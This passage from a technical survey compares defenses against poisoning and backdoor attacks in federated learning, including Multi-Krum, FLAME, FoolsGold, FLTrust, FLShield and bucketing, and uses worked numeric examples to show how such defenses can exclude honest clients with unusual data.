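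Multi-Krum refers to more than one procedure. In the version that Blanchard and colleagues analyzed in 2017, the server runs Krum, keeps the update it selects, and runs Krum again on the rest until it has $c$ updates. This requires $n - c > 2f + 2$, so keeping five updates with $f = 2$ takes at least 12 clients. They also mentioned scoring all the updates once and keeping the best $c$, which needs less computation, but left its robustness as an open question that *Supplementary proofs* later answered. *Source code for fedlib.aggregators.multikrum*, from Blades, a software library for testing such defenses, keeps the best $c$ updates but sets $c = 1$ by default, which is plain Krum.

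The 2017 paper has no experiments, and therefore no test on uneven data. The conference version added experiments, but a NeurIPS reviewer objected in published comments that the datasets, MNIST (60,000 images) and Spambase (4,601 examples), were extremely small. The reviewer also expected plain averaging to stay very competitive at realistically low failure rates. Other researchers later tested Multi-Krum on uneven data and found that it removes honest clients.

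### Seven clients, worked through

In a small example of how that happens, seven clients each send an update with two parameters. Four belong to an honest majority with similar data, one is an honest minority client, and two are attackers who want to push the second parameter up a little. With $f = 2$, Krum scores each update by its distances to its $7 - 2 - 2 = 3$ nearest neighbors.

| Client | Update | Three smallest squared distances | Score | Multi-Krum, keeping five |
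|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority 1 | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.05 | Keeps |
| Majority 2 | (1.1, 0.1) | 0.02, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.10 | Keeps |
| Majority 3 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 | 0.11 | Keeps |
| Majority 4 | (1.0, −0.1) | 0.01, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.11 | Keeps |
| Minority | (0.0, 1.0) | 1.49, 1.62, 1.70 | 4.81 | Drops |
| Attacker 1 | (1.0, 0.3) | 0.01, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.11 | Keeps |
| Attacker 2 | (1.1, 0.3) | 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 | 0.13 | Drops |

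Multi-Krum drops the minority client and one attacker, and keeps the other attacker. The attackers score well partly because they are close to each other, so each has a very near neighbor, which the minority client lacks.

The first attacker also avoids removal because Multi-Krum removes only two clients, and the minority client is one of them. If the minority client held ordinary data and sent (1.0, 0.0) like the first majority client, the attackers would still score 0.11 and 0.13, but no honest client would score above 0.08, so Multi-Krum would remove both attackers.

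The next table compares the combined update under several rules, including two from the previous section: clipping at norm 1 and a trimmed mean that cuts two values at each end. The last column shows how much of the second parameter's change comes from the attackers.

| Rule | Combined update | Weight of minority client | Attackers' part of the second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five honest clients | (0.80, 0.22) | 1/5 | 0 |
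| Plain average of all seven | (0.87, 0.24) | 1/7 | 0.086 |
| Krum | (1.00, 0.00) | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-Krum, keeping five | (1.00, 0.08) | 0 | 0.060 |
| Trimmed mean | (1.00, 0.17) | 0 | 0.100 |
| Clipping at norm 1 | (0.83, 0.23) | 1/7 | 0.079 |

The trimmed mean does worst against the attackers here, for the same reason that Multi-Krum misses one of them. On the second parameter, it cuts the two highest values, the minority client's 1.0 and one attacker's 0.3, which leaves the other attacker's 0.3 as one of only three values to average. Clipping has little effect because the attackers' updates are about as long as everyone else's, but its result is closest to the average of the honest clients and keeps the minority client's contribution. Krum excludes both attackers, but it also ignores the other four honest clients, and it might have chosen an attacker if the attackers' updates had been a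 little closer to the majority's.

The filter looks much better against a cruder attack. Suppose the attackers multiply their updates by ten, as in model replacement, and send (10, 3) and (11, 3). Multi-Krum now gives both updates scores above 170, while the minority client's update scores 5.64. It drops only the two attackers' updates and returns (0.80, 0.22), the average of the honest updates. Clipping keeps both attackers' updates and still returns (0.83, 0.23).

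Identifying attackers depends on the same distinction. In the second case, the server could safely ban the two clients with the highest scores, but in the first, banning the highest scorer would mean banning the minority client, whose score is the highest by a very wide margin.

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a guarantee that shows how much depends on the spread of honest updates. It covers a slight variant of Krum that ignores the $f$ most distant updates instead of $f + 1$. If $S$ is the set of honest clients and $\bar\Delta_S$ their average, the variant's output satisfies

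$$\|\Delta - \bar\Delta_S\|^2 \le 6\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right) \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \|\Delta_i - \bar\Delta_S\|^2 .$$

For the seven clients, the factor in front is 10 and the honest spread is 0.32, so the output lies within about 1.8 of the honest average. This bound is not very informative, since no update in the example is longer than 1.15. Replacing the minority client with another majority client lowers it to about 0.3.

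### FLAME

Krum relies on an estimate of $f$, and it fails against attackers whose updates stay close enough to those of honest clients. FLAME (Nguyen, Rieger et al., 2021) doesn't need this estimate, but it assumes that most clients are honest. Its filter only has to remove the malicious models that deviate most, because clipping and noise are supposed to counter the rest.

1. **Compare directions.** For every pair of clients, the server computes the cosine distance between their local models, $c_{ij} = 1 - \frac{W_i \cdot W_j}{\|W_i\|\,\|W_j\|}$. It is 0 for two models that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles.
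2. **Keep the majority cluster.** HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for regions where points are dense, groups the models by these distances. The server sets the smallest allowed cluster to $n/2 + 1$, so there can be only one cluster, and drops every model outside it as an outlier.
3. **Clip to the median.** The server measures how far each client's model is from the previous shared model and takes the median distance, $S_t$. It shrinks any longer update among the remaining clients to that length.
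4. **Average and add noise.** The server averages the clipped models with equal weights and adds Gaussian noise to every parameter, with standard deviation $\sigma = \lambda S_t$.

FLAME's majority cluster avoids a weakness of earlier filters, some of which always split the updates into two groups and discarded the smaller one. Even without attackers, such a filter discards updates from honest clients. Attackers can also get past it by having a few of their clients send random models as decoys. The decoys form one group, and the backdoored models end up in the other with the honest clients. FLAME can treat both the decoys and the backdoored models as outliers. In a test with 100 clients, 40 of them malicious, Nguyen and colleagues divided the attackers among up to eight backdoors, and none worked.

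Taking the median over all clients, including the rejected ones, prevents attackers from controlling the clipping bound as long as they are a minority. The bound also follows the updates as they shrink during training, so there is no need to choose a fixed $M$. However, a client whose data differs from most other clients' data is likely to send an update longer than the median, so clipping may reduce its influence even if it passes the filter.

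FLAME's first step compares complete local models, meaning the shared model plus the update, so magnifying an update changes the angle being compared. Nguyen and colleagues argue that attackers can't evade the comparison this way because scaling a vector doesn't change its direction, but that holds only when the updates themselves are compared. The majority's (1.0, 0.0) and the minority client's (0.0, 1.0) have a cosine distance of 1 as updates. Added to a shared model of (10, 10), they become (11, 10) and (10, 11), with a cosine distance of about 0.005. The clustering uses relative density, so it may still separate them. Two implementations of FLAME could easily differ in whether they compare models or updates.

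#### How much the filter contributes

To show why the steps should be combined, Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment on network traffic from smart-home devices, using a backdoor that hides a botnet's traffic. Again 40 of 100 clients were malicious. With noise alone, a standard deviation of 0.01 left the attack success rate at 100 percent. Raising it to 0.10 stopped the attack but cut main-task accuracy to 54.2 percent. When the server first filtered the models, a tenth as much noise, 0.01, was enough to bring the attack success rate to 0, with accuracy at 80.5 percent. With filtering and clipping together, accuracy was 100 percent.

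They also give a theoretical argument for the noise. Differential privacy requires a model's behavior to be nearly the same whether or not particular examples were in the training data. If the poisoned examples make almost no difference, there can be no backdoor. The noise factor comes from the standard formula

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}},$$

where smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean a stronger guarantee. But with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $\lambda$ is about 4.8, so the noise on every single parameter would be several times the length of a typical whole update. A usable model probably needs a far larger $\varepsilon$, which gives a far weaker promise. The proof that filtering and clipping reduce the required noise covers only linear models. For neural networks, the support is experimental.

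The experiments mainly tested FLAME against constrain-and-scale, an attack that trains the malicious model to stay close to honest ones. FLAME cut the attack success rate from 100 to 0 percent on Reddit word prediction and from 81.9 to 0 percent on CIFAR-10. Main-task accuracy was 22.3 and 91.9 percent, respectively, slightly below the 22.7 and 92.2 percent measured without an attack. Krum left the attack success rate at 100 percent on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, FLAME also reduced the success rate of a distributed backdoor attack from 93.8 to 3.2 percent and that of edge-case backdoors from 42.8 to 4.0 percent, though accuracy in the edge-case test fell from 84.3 to 79.3 percent.

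Nguyen and colleagues define the filter's true positive rate unusually, as the share of removed models that were malicious, a measure normally called precision. Under the constrain-and-scale attack, it was 22.2 percent on Reddit and 23.8 percent on CIFAR-10, so FLAME removed more than three honest models for every malicious one. On Reddit, every model it kept was honest. On CIFAR-10, about 14 percent of the models it kept were malicious, so FLAME relied on clipping and noise to neutralize them.

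These figures support the claim that false positives do little harm, since accuracy hardly fell even though FLAME discarded so many honest updates. But main-task accuracy is averaged over the whole test set. If the discarded clients had unusual data, accuracy would drop on only a small part of the test set, and the average might hardly change.

Another test comes close to isolating the filter's effect. It used the smart-home data and 200 clients, 80 of them attackers. Each attacker poisoned a different share of its data, between 5 and 20 percent, so that the malicious models filled the gap between the honest models and the worst backdoored ones. The filter alone removed only honest models, about two thirds of the models it kept were malicious, and the attack succeeded every time. Adding clipping and noise cut the attack success rate to 0, with 100 percent accuracy, so the filter contributed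 almost nothing to the defense.

#### FLAME on uneven data

Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME on uneven splits of CIFAR-10. They divided the clients into ten groups, one for each class, and gave each client a fixed share of images from its group's class, with the rest drawn at random. When that share is 0 percent, the data are IID, and when it is 100 percent, every client holds a single class. For edge-case backdoors, they used Dirichlet splits with different values of alpha instead.

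FLAME kept the success rate of constrain-and-scale at 0 percent for every split. On the more even splits, the filter let only honest models through. On very uneven ones, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that FLAME did not detect the malicious models, so the protection must have come from clipping and from noise, whose level rose automatically to compensate. Main-task accuracy was 91.9 percent when 60 percent of each client's images came from one class and 91.0 percent when all of them did. FLAME also stopped the edge-case attack at every alpha, and accuracy stayed about the same as without a defense.

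FLAME could do more harm over a full training run than the small loss of accuracy suggests, because that loss was measured in a single round when the shared model was already close to convergence. Honest updates are small by then, and a model that has already learned all ten classes won't lose much if the server leaves out some clients once. If the server excluded a minority client from the first round on, the model might never learn from that client's data. The Reddit and smart-home data are naturally uneven, but their unevenness is fixed, so they don't show how the loss of accuracy grows as clients' data become more different.

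### Filtering on low frequencies

Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues (2023) argue in *FreqFed* that attackers can train their models to pass any check on distances between parameters, and propose transforming the parameters before comparing them. The server treats each client's parameters as a signal and applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies. It keeps only the low frequencies, which hold most of the signal's energy and which networks tend to learn first. It then computes the cosine distances between clients' low-frequency components, clusters the clients with HDBSCAN and averages the models in the largest cluster. FreqFed doesn't clip updates or add noise, so the defense depends on excluding backdoored models through clustering.

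With CIFAR-10 split nearly evenly among clients and 30 percent of them malicious, FreqFed reduced the success rate of the constrain-and-scale attack from 100 to 0 percent, with accuracy at 91.9 percent. Fereidooni and colleagues also varied the split, much as in the FLAME tests, and report that FreqFed still separated malicious from honest models when every client held a single class.

That result is surprising because, with single-class clients, honest models should fall into about ten groups, and attackers who share a target could form the largest one. Unlike FLAME, FreqFed doesn't require the winning cluster to contain a majority of the clients. FLAME's filter missed the attackers under similar conditions, in work by several of the same researchers. The low frequencies may carry a clearer signal of poisoning, but Fereidooni and colleagues support this with intuition and experiments rather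 than a proof. Independent tests matter more for FreqFed than for FLAME, which also has clipping and noise to limit attacks that its filter misses.

### When the attackers look too much alike

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduces FoolsGold, which treats unusually similar updates as suspicious, rather than unusually different ones. It defends against sybils, the many fake accounts that one attacker can create to join the training. Sybils can easily outnumber honest clients, which breaks any rule that trusts the majority. But sybils share a goal, so their updates should resemble one another more than honest clients' updates do. Uneven data helps this defense because it makes honest clients' updates differ more.

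Fung and colleagues gave each of ten honest clients images of a single MNIST digit and added attackers who trained on 1s labeled as 7s. This attack flips labels and uses no trigger, but its mechanism is similar to a backdoor's. One attacker made the undefended model misread 35.9 percent of 1s as 7s. Two attackers raised that to 96.2 percent, since only one honest client had any 1s.

FoolsGold computes the cosine similarity $cs_{ij}$ between every two clients, where 1 means that their updates point the same way. It can use each client's updates added up over all rounds, so that two sybils whose updates differ in one round by chance still look alike over time. It can also give more weight to the parameters that matter most to the model's output. A correction then lowers the similarity for clients that resemble a sybil only by accident. The client's weight starts at

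$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j cs_{ij},$$

and the server rescales the weights so that the largest is 1. A final step pushes them toward the extremes. At the default setting, clients below about 0.38 get no weight at all and those above about 0.62 get full weight. FoolsGold therefore mostly acts as a filter, and it needs neither an estimate of $f$ nor an honest majority.

In experiments by Fung and colleagues, FoolsGold kept working with 990 sybils against 10 honest clients. They also tested uneven data with five sybils and ten honest clients on MNIST and a set of face photographs, varying the data of both groups from a single class per client to an even mix. The highest attack rate in any combination was below 1 percent. Even honest clients with the same mix of data sent recognizably different updates, because each one trained on different random batches.

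How far that holds depends on how noisy the updates are. FoolsGold fails on the seven clients from the worked example when it uses no history and no weighting of parameters, the settings in most of Fung and colleagues' own tests. The two attackers have a cosine similarity of 0.9997, but the second and third majority clients are even more similar, at 0.9998. FoolsGold gives zero weight to all six clients whose updates point roughly the same way and full weight to the minority client, so the combined update is (0.0, 1.0). On the same data, Multi-Krum instead ignores the minority client.

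Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern in their comparison. FoolsGold reduced the success rate of the constrain-and-scale attack to 0 percent on Reddit, where users write about different things. On CIFAR-10, where clients held random images, the attack's success rate was 100 percent and accuracy fell to 52.3 percent.

A lone attacker has no other attacker to resemble, and FoolsGold performed worst against single attackers in Fung and colleagues' tests too. In one test, on network traffic records, it penalized an honest client for resembling the attacker. They recommend combining FoolsGold with a defense that handles a small number of attackers, such as Multi-Krum. Attackers can also disguise their similarity. One adds a random vector to its update and another subtracts the same vector, which leaves the sum of the two updates unchanged. If the attackers in the worked example use the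 vector (0, 1), they send (1.0, 1.3) and (1.1, −0.7), and their similarity drops from 0.9997 to about 0.09. To counter this, Fung and colleagues weight parameters by importance, which should make noise hidden in unimportant parameters useless.

### Seeing individual updates

All of these filters compare clients one by one, so the server has to see each client's update, which secure aggregation hides. Fung and colleagues assume that the system doesn't use secure aggregation. Going without it weakens privacy, because an individual update can leak information about the data behind it, such as whether a particular record was in a client's training set. Seeing individual updates also makes it possible to identify attackers, so a system that hides who sent which update loses one of the reasons for filtering.

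Nguyen and colleagues describe a private version of FLAME that avoids most of this conflict by using two servers. Each client splits its update into two random-looking parts that add up to the real one and sends one part to each server. The servers then use cryptographic protocols to compare, cluster, clip and average the updates without either server seeing a complete one. HDBSCAN needs too much computation to run this way, so the private version uses DBSCAN, a simpler algorithm that decides which models belong together using one fixed distance. The updates stay private only as long as the two servers don't share what they receive.

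## Checking updates against data the server trusts

Krum and FLAME work only if most clients are honest, and FoolsGold works only if attackers resemble one another more than honest clients do. If neither is true, the server can't identify the honest clients by comparing updates. Suppose seven of ten clients push a parameter up and three push it down. The ten updates look the same whether the seven are honest clients or fake accounts run by one attacker.

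Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) argue in *FLTrust* that earlier rules fail because any client could be malicious, which leaves the server with no root of trust. They give the server its own small, clean dataset, called the root dataset. In each round, the server trains on this dataset to estimate roughly what an honest update should look like, then compares each client's update with that estimate instead of with other clients' updates.

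The strongest argument for this approach is that it doesn't require an honest majority, because even a thousand fake clients wouldn't change what the server computes from its own examples. The server also doesn't have to estimate the number of attackers, and the clients do no extra work.

### How FLTrust works

In each round, the server trains the current shared model on the root dataset, just as the clients train it on their own data. This produces a server update, $\Delta_0$. The server then gives each client a trust score, which is the cosine similarity between the client's update and its own, with negative values set to zero:

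$$TS_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_0}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_0\|}\right)$$

An update that is perpendicular to the server's, or points away from it, scores 0 and drops out. Because the score ignores length, the server also rescales every update to the length of its own:

$$\tilde\Delta_i = \frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}\,\Delta_i$$

This cancels any magnification by attackers. It also lengthens short updates, which Cao and colleagues think are more likely to come from honest clients. Finally, the server takes the average weighted by trust score:

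$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_i TS_i\,\tilde\Delta_i}{\sum_i TS_i}$$

FLTrust uses the server's own update only as a reference and leaves it out of the average. When Cao and colleagues included it with a trust score of 1, accuracy on an uneven split of MNIST dropped from 94 to 6 percent under an attack optimized against FLTrust. FLTrust also needs the client updates, since training on the 100 root examples alone gave 79 percent accuracy, compared with 95 percent for FLTrust without an attack.

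The seven clients from the previous section show what happens to an honest client with unusual data. In the first case below, the root dataset resembles the majority's data and the server update is (1.0, 0.05). In the second, it represents all five honest clients equally, so the server update is their average, (0.80, 0.22).

| Client | Update | Trust score, majority-like root data | Weight | Trust score, representative root data | Weight |
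|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority 1 | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.999 | 16.7% | 0.964 | 15.7% |
| Majority 2 | (1.1, 0.1) | 0.999 | 16.7% | 0.984 | 16.0% |
| Majority 3 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.998 | 16.7% | 0.988 | 16.1% |
| Majority 4 | (1.0, −0.1) | 0.989 | 16.5% | 0.933 | 15.2% |
| Minority | (0.0, 1.0) | 0.050 | 0.8% | 0.265 | 4.3% |
| Attacker 1 | (1.0, 0.3) | 0.971 | 16.2% | 1.000 | 16.3% |
| Attacker 2 | (1.1, 0.3) | 0.977 | 16.3% | 1.000 | 16.3% |

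In the first case, the minority client's update is nearly perpendicular to the server's, so it gets less than 1 percent of the weight, compared with 14 percent under a plain average. The attackers together get 33 percent, up from 29. The combined update is (0.98, 0.12), and the attackers contribute 0.090 of the 0.12, slightly more than the 0.086 they contribute under a plain average. Representative root data helps the minority client only a little, and it gives the attackers the highest scores, because their updates lean slightly toward the minority client's direction, as the average of the honest updates does.

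FLTrust does much better against cruder attacks. If the attackers multiply their updates by ten, the result is still (0.98, 0.12), whereas a plain average would give (3.57, 1.01). Any number of clients could send (−5, 0) without affecting the result, since their trust scores would all be 0.

The convergence proof is based on the same two properties. The combined update is never longer than the server's, and it never points away from it, however many clients are malicious. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the distance to the best parameters $w^*$ after $t$ rounds satisfies

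$$\|w_t - w^*\| \le (1-\rho)^t\,\|w_0 - w^*\| + \frac{12\,\eta\,\epsilon}{\rho}, \qquad \epsilon = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{|D_0|}}\,\sqrt{d\ln 6 + \ln\frac{3}{\delta}}$$

where $|D_0|$ is the size of the root dataset, $d$ the number of parameters, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma$ a measure of how much gradients vary between examples. If the constant $\rho$, which depends on the loss function and the learning rate, is positive, the first term vanishes over time and the second remains. With 100 root examples and a million parameters, $\epsilon$ is about 190 times $\sigma$, so the guarantee is very loose for large networks. It also requires a strongly convex loss and assumes that the root dataset and every client's data come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover uneven data at all.

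### How good the root data has to be

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six classification tasks with 20 percent malicious clients. In every round, all clients took part and trained for one step. In the backdoor attack, malicious clients added triggered images to their data and multiplied their updates by the total number of clients. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust held the attack success rate to 2 percent with 82 percent main-task accuracy, close to the 84 percent that FedAvg reached without an attack. The median and the trimmed mean left the attack success rate at 96 percent. Krum reduced it to 7 percent, but its main-task accuracy was only 56 percent.

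The attack was easy to notice even without a defense, though, because under FedAvg it cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to 10 percent, no better than guessing. Twenty clients each magnified their updates a hundredfold, when one such client would have been enough to replace the model. Rescaling is designed to counter this kind of attack. The attack optimized against FLTrust aimed to reduce accuracy, not plant a backdoor, so these experiments don't show how FLTrust handles a backdoor designed to get past it.

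Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023), who proposed a competing defense in *FLShield*, tested FLTrust against a distributed backdoor attack with 40 percent malicious clients. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 20.2 percent with FLTrust, 66.3 percent with FedAvg and 4.7 percent with FLAME. In the seven-client example, too, the attackers scored well because most of their update agreed with the server's. Clean root examples don't contain the trigger, so the server update probably provides little information about the parameters that respond to it.

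The claim about honest majorities held up better. On an uneven split of MNIST, the magnified backdoor's success rate stayed close to zero even when 95 percent of the clients were malicious. Updates dominated by poisoned examples probably point far enough from the server's update that a few honest clients can outweigh them. Under the optimized attack, accuracy stayed close to that of FedAvg without an attack until 40 to 60 percent of the clients were malicious, depending on the dataset.

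The root dataset can be small. Cao and colleagues varied its size from 50 to 500 examples on the uneven MNIST split and found that 100 were enough, with only slight gains beyond that. The mix of classes in the root dataset matters more than its size. To test this, they drew a growing share of the 100 examples from a single class and the rest evenly from the others. The table shows main-task accuracy in percent.

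| Data | Attack | Unbiased root data | 40% from one class | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, uneven split | None | 95 | 94 | 92 | 89 | 20 |
| MNIST, uneven split | Optimized | 94 | 92 | 87 | 10 | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | None | 89 | 88 | 85 | 84 | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Optimized | 86 | 84 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 82 | 82 | 79 | 10 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Optimized | 80 | 73 | 32 | 10 | 10 |
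| Phone sensor data | None | 96 | 94 | 94 | 93 | 52 |
| Phone sensor data | Optimized | 95 | 94 | 91 | 52 | 52 |

FLTrust works fairly well when 40 percent of the root dataset comes from one class, but an attacker can exploit a stronger bias. On CIFAR-10, a bias of 80 percent left only about two examples of each other class in the root dataset, and the model learned nothing even without an attacker. The backdoor's success rate stayed at or below 6 percent on all six tasks for biases up to 80 percent, but that includes the useless CIFAR-10 model.

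The tests of uneven client data were less demanding. On the image tasks, about half of each client's examples came from one class and the rest were spread evenly over the others. By the distance measure from the first section, this split scores 0.8 with ten classes, while a Dirichlet split would average about 0.9 at alpha 0.5 and 1.4 at alpha 0.1. The phone sensor data comes from 30 real users, but they contributed similar amounts, between 281 and 409 examples each. Without an attack, FLTrust's accuracy on these tasks was at most 1 percentage point below FedAvg's, except on CIFAR-10, where it was 2 points below.

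Ye and colleagues tested FLTrust on more uneven splits, and backdoors still succeeded more than 92 percent of the time. They attribute this to some honest clients having data that differs from the server's clean data, which makes those clients' updates look suspicious. The minority client in the worked example has the same problem.

### Whether the server may hold data

Some researchers reject FLTrust's premise that the server has a clean dataset, since federated learning exists so that the server doesn't need data. Kabir and colleagues call the premise impractical in privacy-sensitive applications and in conflict with the fundamentals of federated learning. Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) add in *CrowdGuard* that clients are reluctant to share data with the server because doing so would undermine federated learning's privacy advantage.

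Cao and colleagues reply that the data needn't come from clients. Google has its own employees type on its Gboard keyboard to create such a dataset for next-word prediction, and a company that wants to recognize digits can pay people to label some, which costs little for 100 examples. They acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if the root dataset is poisoned, for instance because an insider tampered with it or the examples came from the internet. They see this as another reason to collect a small dataset by hand.

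This reply largely meets the privacy objection, since no client has to give up any data. Kabir and colleagues' other objection, that a dataset collected by the server may not represent the clients, is harder to answer. A company can pay people to write digits, but it can't easily produce scans of a rare disease. Cao and colleagues drew their root datasets from the same pool of images as the clients' data, without overlap, so even their biased root datasets contained the same kinds of images in different proportions. Employees who type on a keyboard may differ from its users in ways that these tests don't cover, such as dialect or age.

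A server could also use public or synthetic data, but the bias results suggest that the mix would have to be reasonably close to that of the clients' data. Purely random inputs are even easier to obtain, but Rieger and colleagues note that models don't make meaningful predictions on them.

### Clients as validators

The clients already have the varied data that the server lacks, so in some defenses they test one another's models. But a malicious client can lie about the results, and a client that receives another's model can try to reconstruct the data used to train it.

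FLShield deals with the privacy problem by sending out blends instead of individual models. In one version, the server mixes each client's update with a weighted average of the others, giving more weight to those that point in a similar direction to the client's. By default, the client's own update makes up 25 percent of the blend. In the other version, which suits systems with many clients, the server clusters the updates and averages each cluster. Kabir and colleagues tried to reconstruct training images from the blends and got nothing recognizable. Blending was also necessary for detection, which failed when validators tested the clients' models directly.

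Each validator measures how much a blended model $E$ improves on the previous shared model $G$, separately for each class $c$ in its own data $D_v$:

$$\ell_{v,c}(E) = \operatorname*{mean}_{(x,y)\in D_v,\ y=c} \big[L(G;x,y) - L(E;x,y)\big]$$

Here $L$ is the loss, so a positive number means the model improved on that class. A validator with too few examples of a class leaves the value blank, and the server estimates it from the other reports. The server then discards reports that look like outliers, averages the rest and scores each blend by its worst class. It keeps the highest-scoring half of the blends, clips the original updates behind them and averages the clipped updates.

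A backdoor can be detected from these scores even though validators have no triggered images. A malicious client that trains on more triggered examples has fewer ordinary ones in each batch, so its model improves less on ordinary data. Kabir and colleagues found in a test that attackers avoided detection only when they poisoned so few examples per batch that the backdoor failed even under FedAvg. Against the distributed backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, FLShield reduced the attack success rate to about 1.7 percent.

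CrowdGuard instead sends each client's model to the validators, but only inside secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read. Rieger and colleagues designed it mainly for small groups of institutions such as hospitals, whose computers are likely to have this hardware.

1. The validator runs its own examples through each client's model and through the shared model, and records the outputs of every layer.
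2. It measures how far each client's outputs are from the shared model's, relative to the distance for its own local model. A backdoored model may answer ordinary inputs correctly, but Rieger and colleagues argue that it can't hide the changes in every layer.
3. Statistical tests check whether the models contain outliers. If they do, the validator splits the models into two groups, marks the smaller one as poisoned and repeats the test on the rest.
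4. The validators send their votes to the server, which clusters them, drops the smaller group and uses the most common set of votes in the larger one.

The enclave keeps models private but doesn't guarantee honest votes, because a malicious client can feed it false data. CrowdGuard therefore needs most validators to be honest, and FLShield assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. Using clients as validators gives up the main advantage of a root dataset, which is that it doesn't require an honest majority.

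#### When validators lack a client's classes

In tests by Kabir and colleagues, half of each client's data came from one of ten classes. The average distance between validators' reports was hardly larger between groups with different main classes (0.0128) than within groups (0.0126). But the validators and the clients they judged all had examples of all ten classes. The attack in the deliberately uneven splits was label flipping without a trigger.

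FLShield can score an honest client below an attacker when the client has only a few classes. Suppose there are three diseases and a hospital sees almost only the first. Its model might reduce the loss on that disease by 0.30 but increase it on the others by 0.05 and 0.40, because local training has undone some of what the shared model had learned. A backdoored model trained on all three might reduce the losses by 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05. FLShield scores each model by its worst class, so without blending the hospital gets −0.40 and the attacker 0.05. Blending should reduce this effect but may not remove it.

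Ye and colleagues found that as label skew grew, honest clients' scores fell toward those of attackers, and FLShield failed on the most skewed splits. Kabir and colleagues consider it a strength that FLShield removes honest updates that generalize poorly, and they credit this for the cases where it did better than a filter that removed exactly the malicious updates. FLShield also rejects about half of the clients when there are no attackers, and the rejected clients are likely to include those with the narrowest data.

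CrowdGuard has a similar problem. Rieger and colleagues report that it identified every malicious and every honest client on all their uneven splits, including one with ten clients that each held a different class. Ye and colleagues found that it failed under both label skew and quantity skew. They explain that when a validator's classes differ from those an honest client trained on, the client's model looks backdoored because it is biased toward its own most common class. Small datasets make this mistake more likely because honest models overfit to them, and their outputs then differ from those of other honest models.

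## Adjusting aggregation to honest differences between clients

Some researchers see the exclusion of unusual honest clients as a problem that better server design could solve. Honest differences partly cancel out when the server averages several clients' updates, and a client's mix of classes leaves traces in its update. If the server adjusts for these differences first, an update that still looks odd is better evidence of an attack.

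Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, designed attacks that get past aggregation rules built for clients with identical data. They then proposed a simple addition to those rules and proved that training with it converges when clients hold different data. They describe this as the first such guarantee under realistic assumptions.

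### Averaging before comparing

Bucketing adds one step before an existing rule such as Krum or the median. In each round the server shuffles the $n$ updates, divides them into groups of $s$ and averages each group $G_b$:

$$y_b = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i \in G_b} \Delta_i$$

The robust rule then receives the $n/s$ averages instead of the individual updates. Averages of honest updates lie closer together than the updates themselves, so a client with unusual data stands out less. The extra computation is negligible.

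Suppose 20 clients take part, 2 of them malicious, and the server randomly pairs the clients and averages each pair's updates. The average of two honest updates has about half the variance of a single update. But the two attackers land in different pairs with probability 18/19, in which case 2 of the 10 averages contain a malicious update, and the share of contaminated inputs rises from 10 to 20 percent. Each attacker can then move its pair's average anywhere by sending a large enough update.

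Averaging updates in groups before applying Krum reduces how many attackers it can tolerate, which limits the size of the groups. Krum's proof covers up to 8 attackers among 20 single updates, but only 3 contaminated averages among 10. Groups of four would leave five averages, two of them probably contaminated, which is more than the proof covers.

The halving also holds only on average. *Fixing by Mixing* points out that no group size guarantees less spread in every round, even without attackers. If four honest clients send 0, 0, 1 and 1 and are shuffled into pairs, there is a one in three chance that equal updates are paired together, and the averages are then as far apart as the updates were. Attackers can do the most damage in those rounds.

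The alternative in *Fixing by Mixing* is nearest-neighbor mixing, which leaves nothing to chance. The server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, counting the update itself:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j \in N_i} \Delta_j$$

With 20 clients and 2 attackers, each $y_i$ averages 18 updates, at least 16 of them honest. The robust rule still receives 20 inputs, so the attackers' share stays at 10 percent. In experiments, mixing estimated the average of the honest updates more accurately than bucketing throughout training.

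For the seven clients in the earlier examples, mixing changes the minority client's update from (0.0, 1.0) to (0.80, 0.34), because four of the five updates in its average belong to majority clients and attackers. The spread of the honest updates falls from 0.32 to about 0.02, which makes robust aggregation easier. The server no longer has to reject the minority client, but that client's original update has little influence. It is not among the nearest neighbors of any other client's update, so it appears in none of the other six averages. Even if the server simply averaged all seven mixed results, its weight would be 1/35, compared with 1/7 under a plain average of the original updates.

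### The error that no rule can remove

Some error remains however the server combines the updates. Suppose 18 of 20 clients send 0 for a parameter and two send 1. The two may be attackers, in which case the honest average is 0. They may instead be honest minority clients, while two attackers hide among the 18 by copying the majority, in which case the honest average is 2/18, or about 0.11. The server receives the same 20 numbers in both cases, so any rule gives the same answer and is off by at least 0.056 in one of them.

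The same argument works for any number of clients. If $\zeta^2$ is the variance of the honest updates in the second case, then for any rule the squared error in one of the two cases is at least

$$\frac{f}{4(n-2f)}\,\zeta^2 .$$

When attackers are few, this is roughly a quarter of the attacker fraction times the variance between honest clients. With 2 attackers among 20 clients, it is about 3 percent of that variance, and with 8 attackers it is 50 percent. More rounds don't help, because each round has the same ambiguity.

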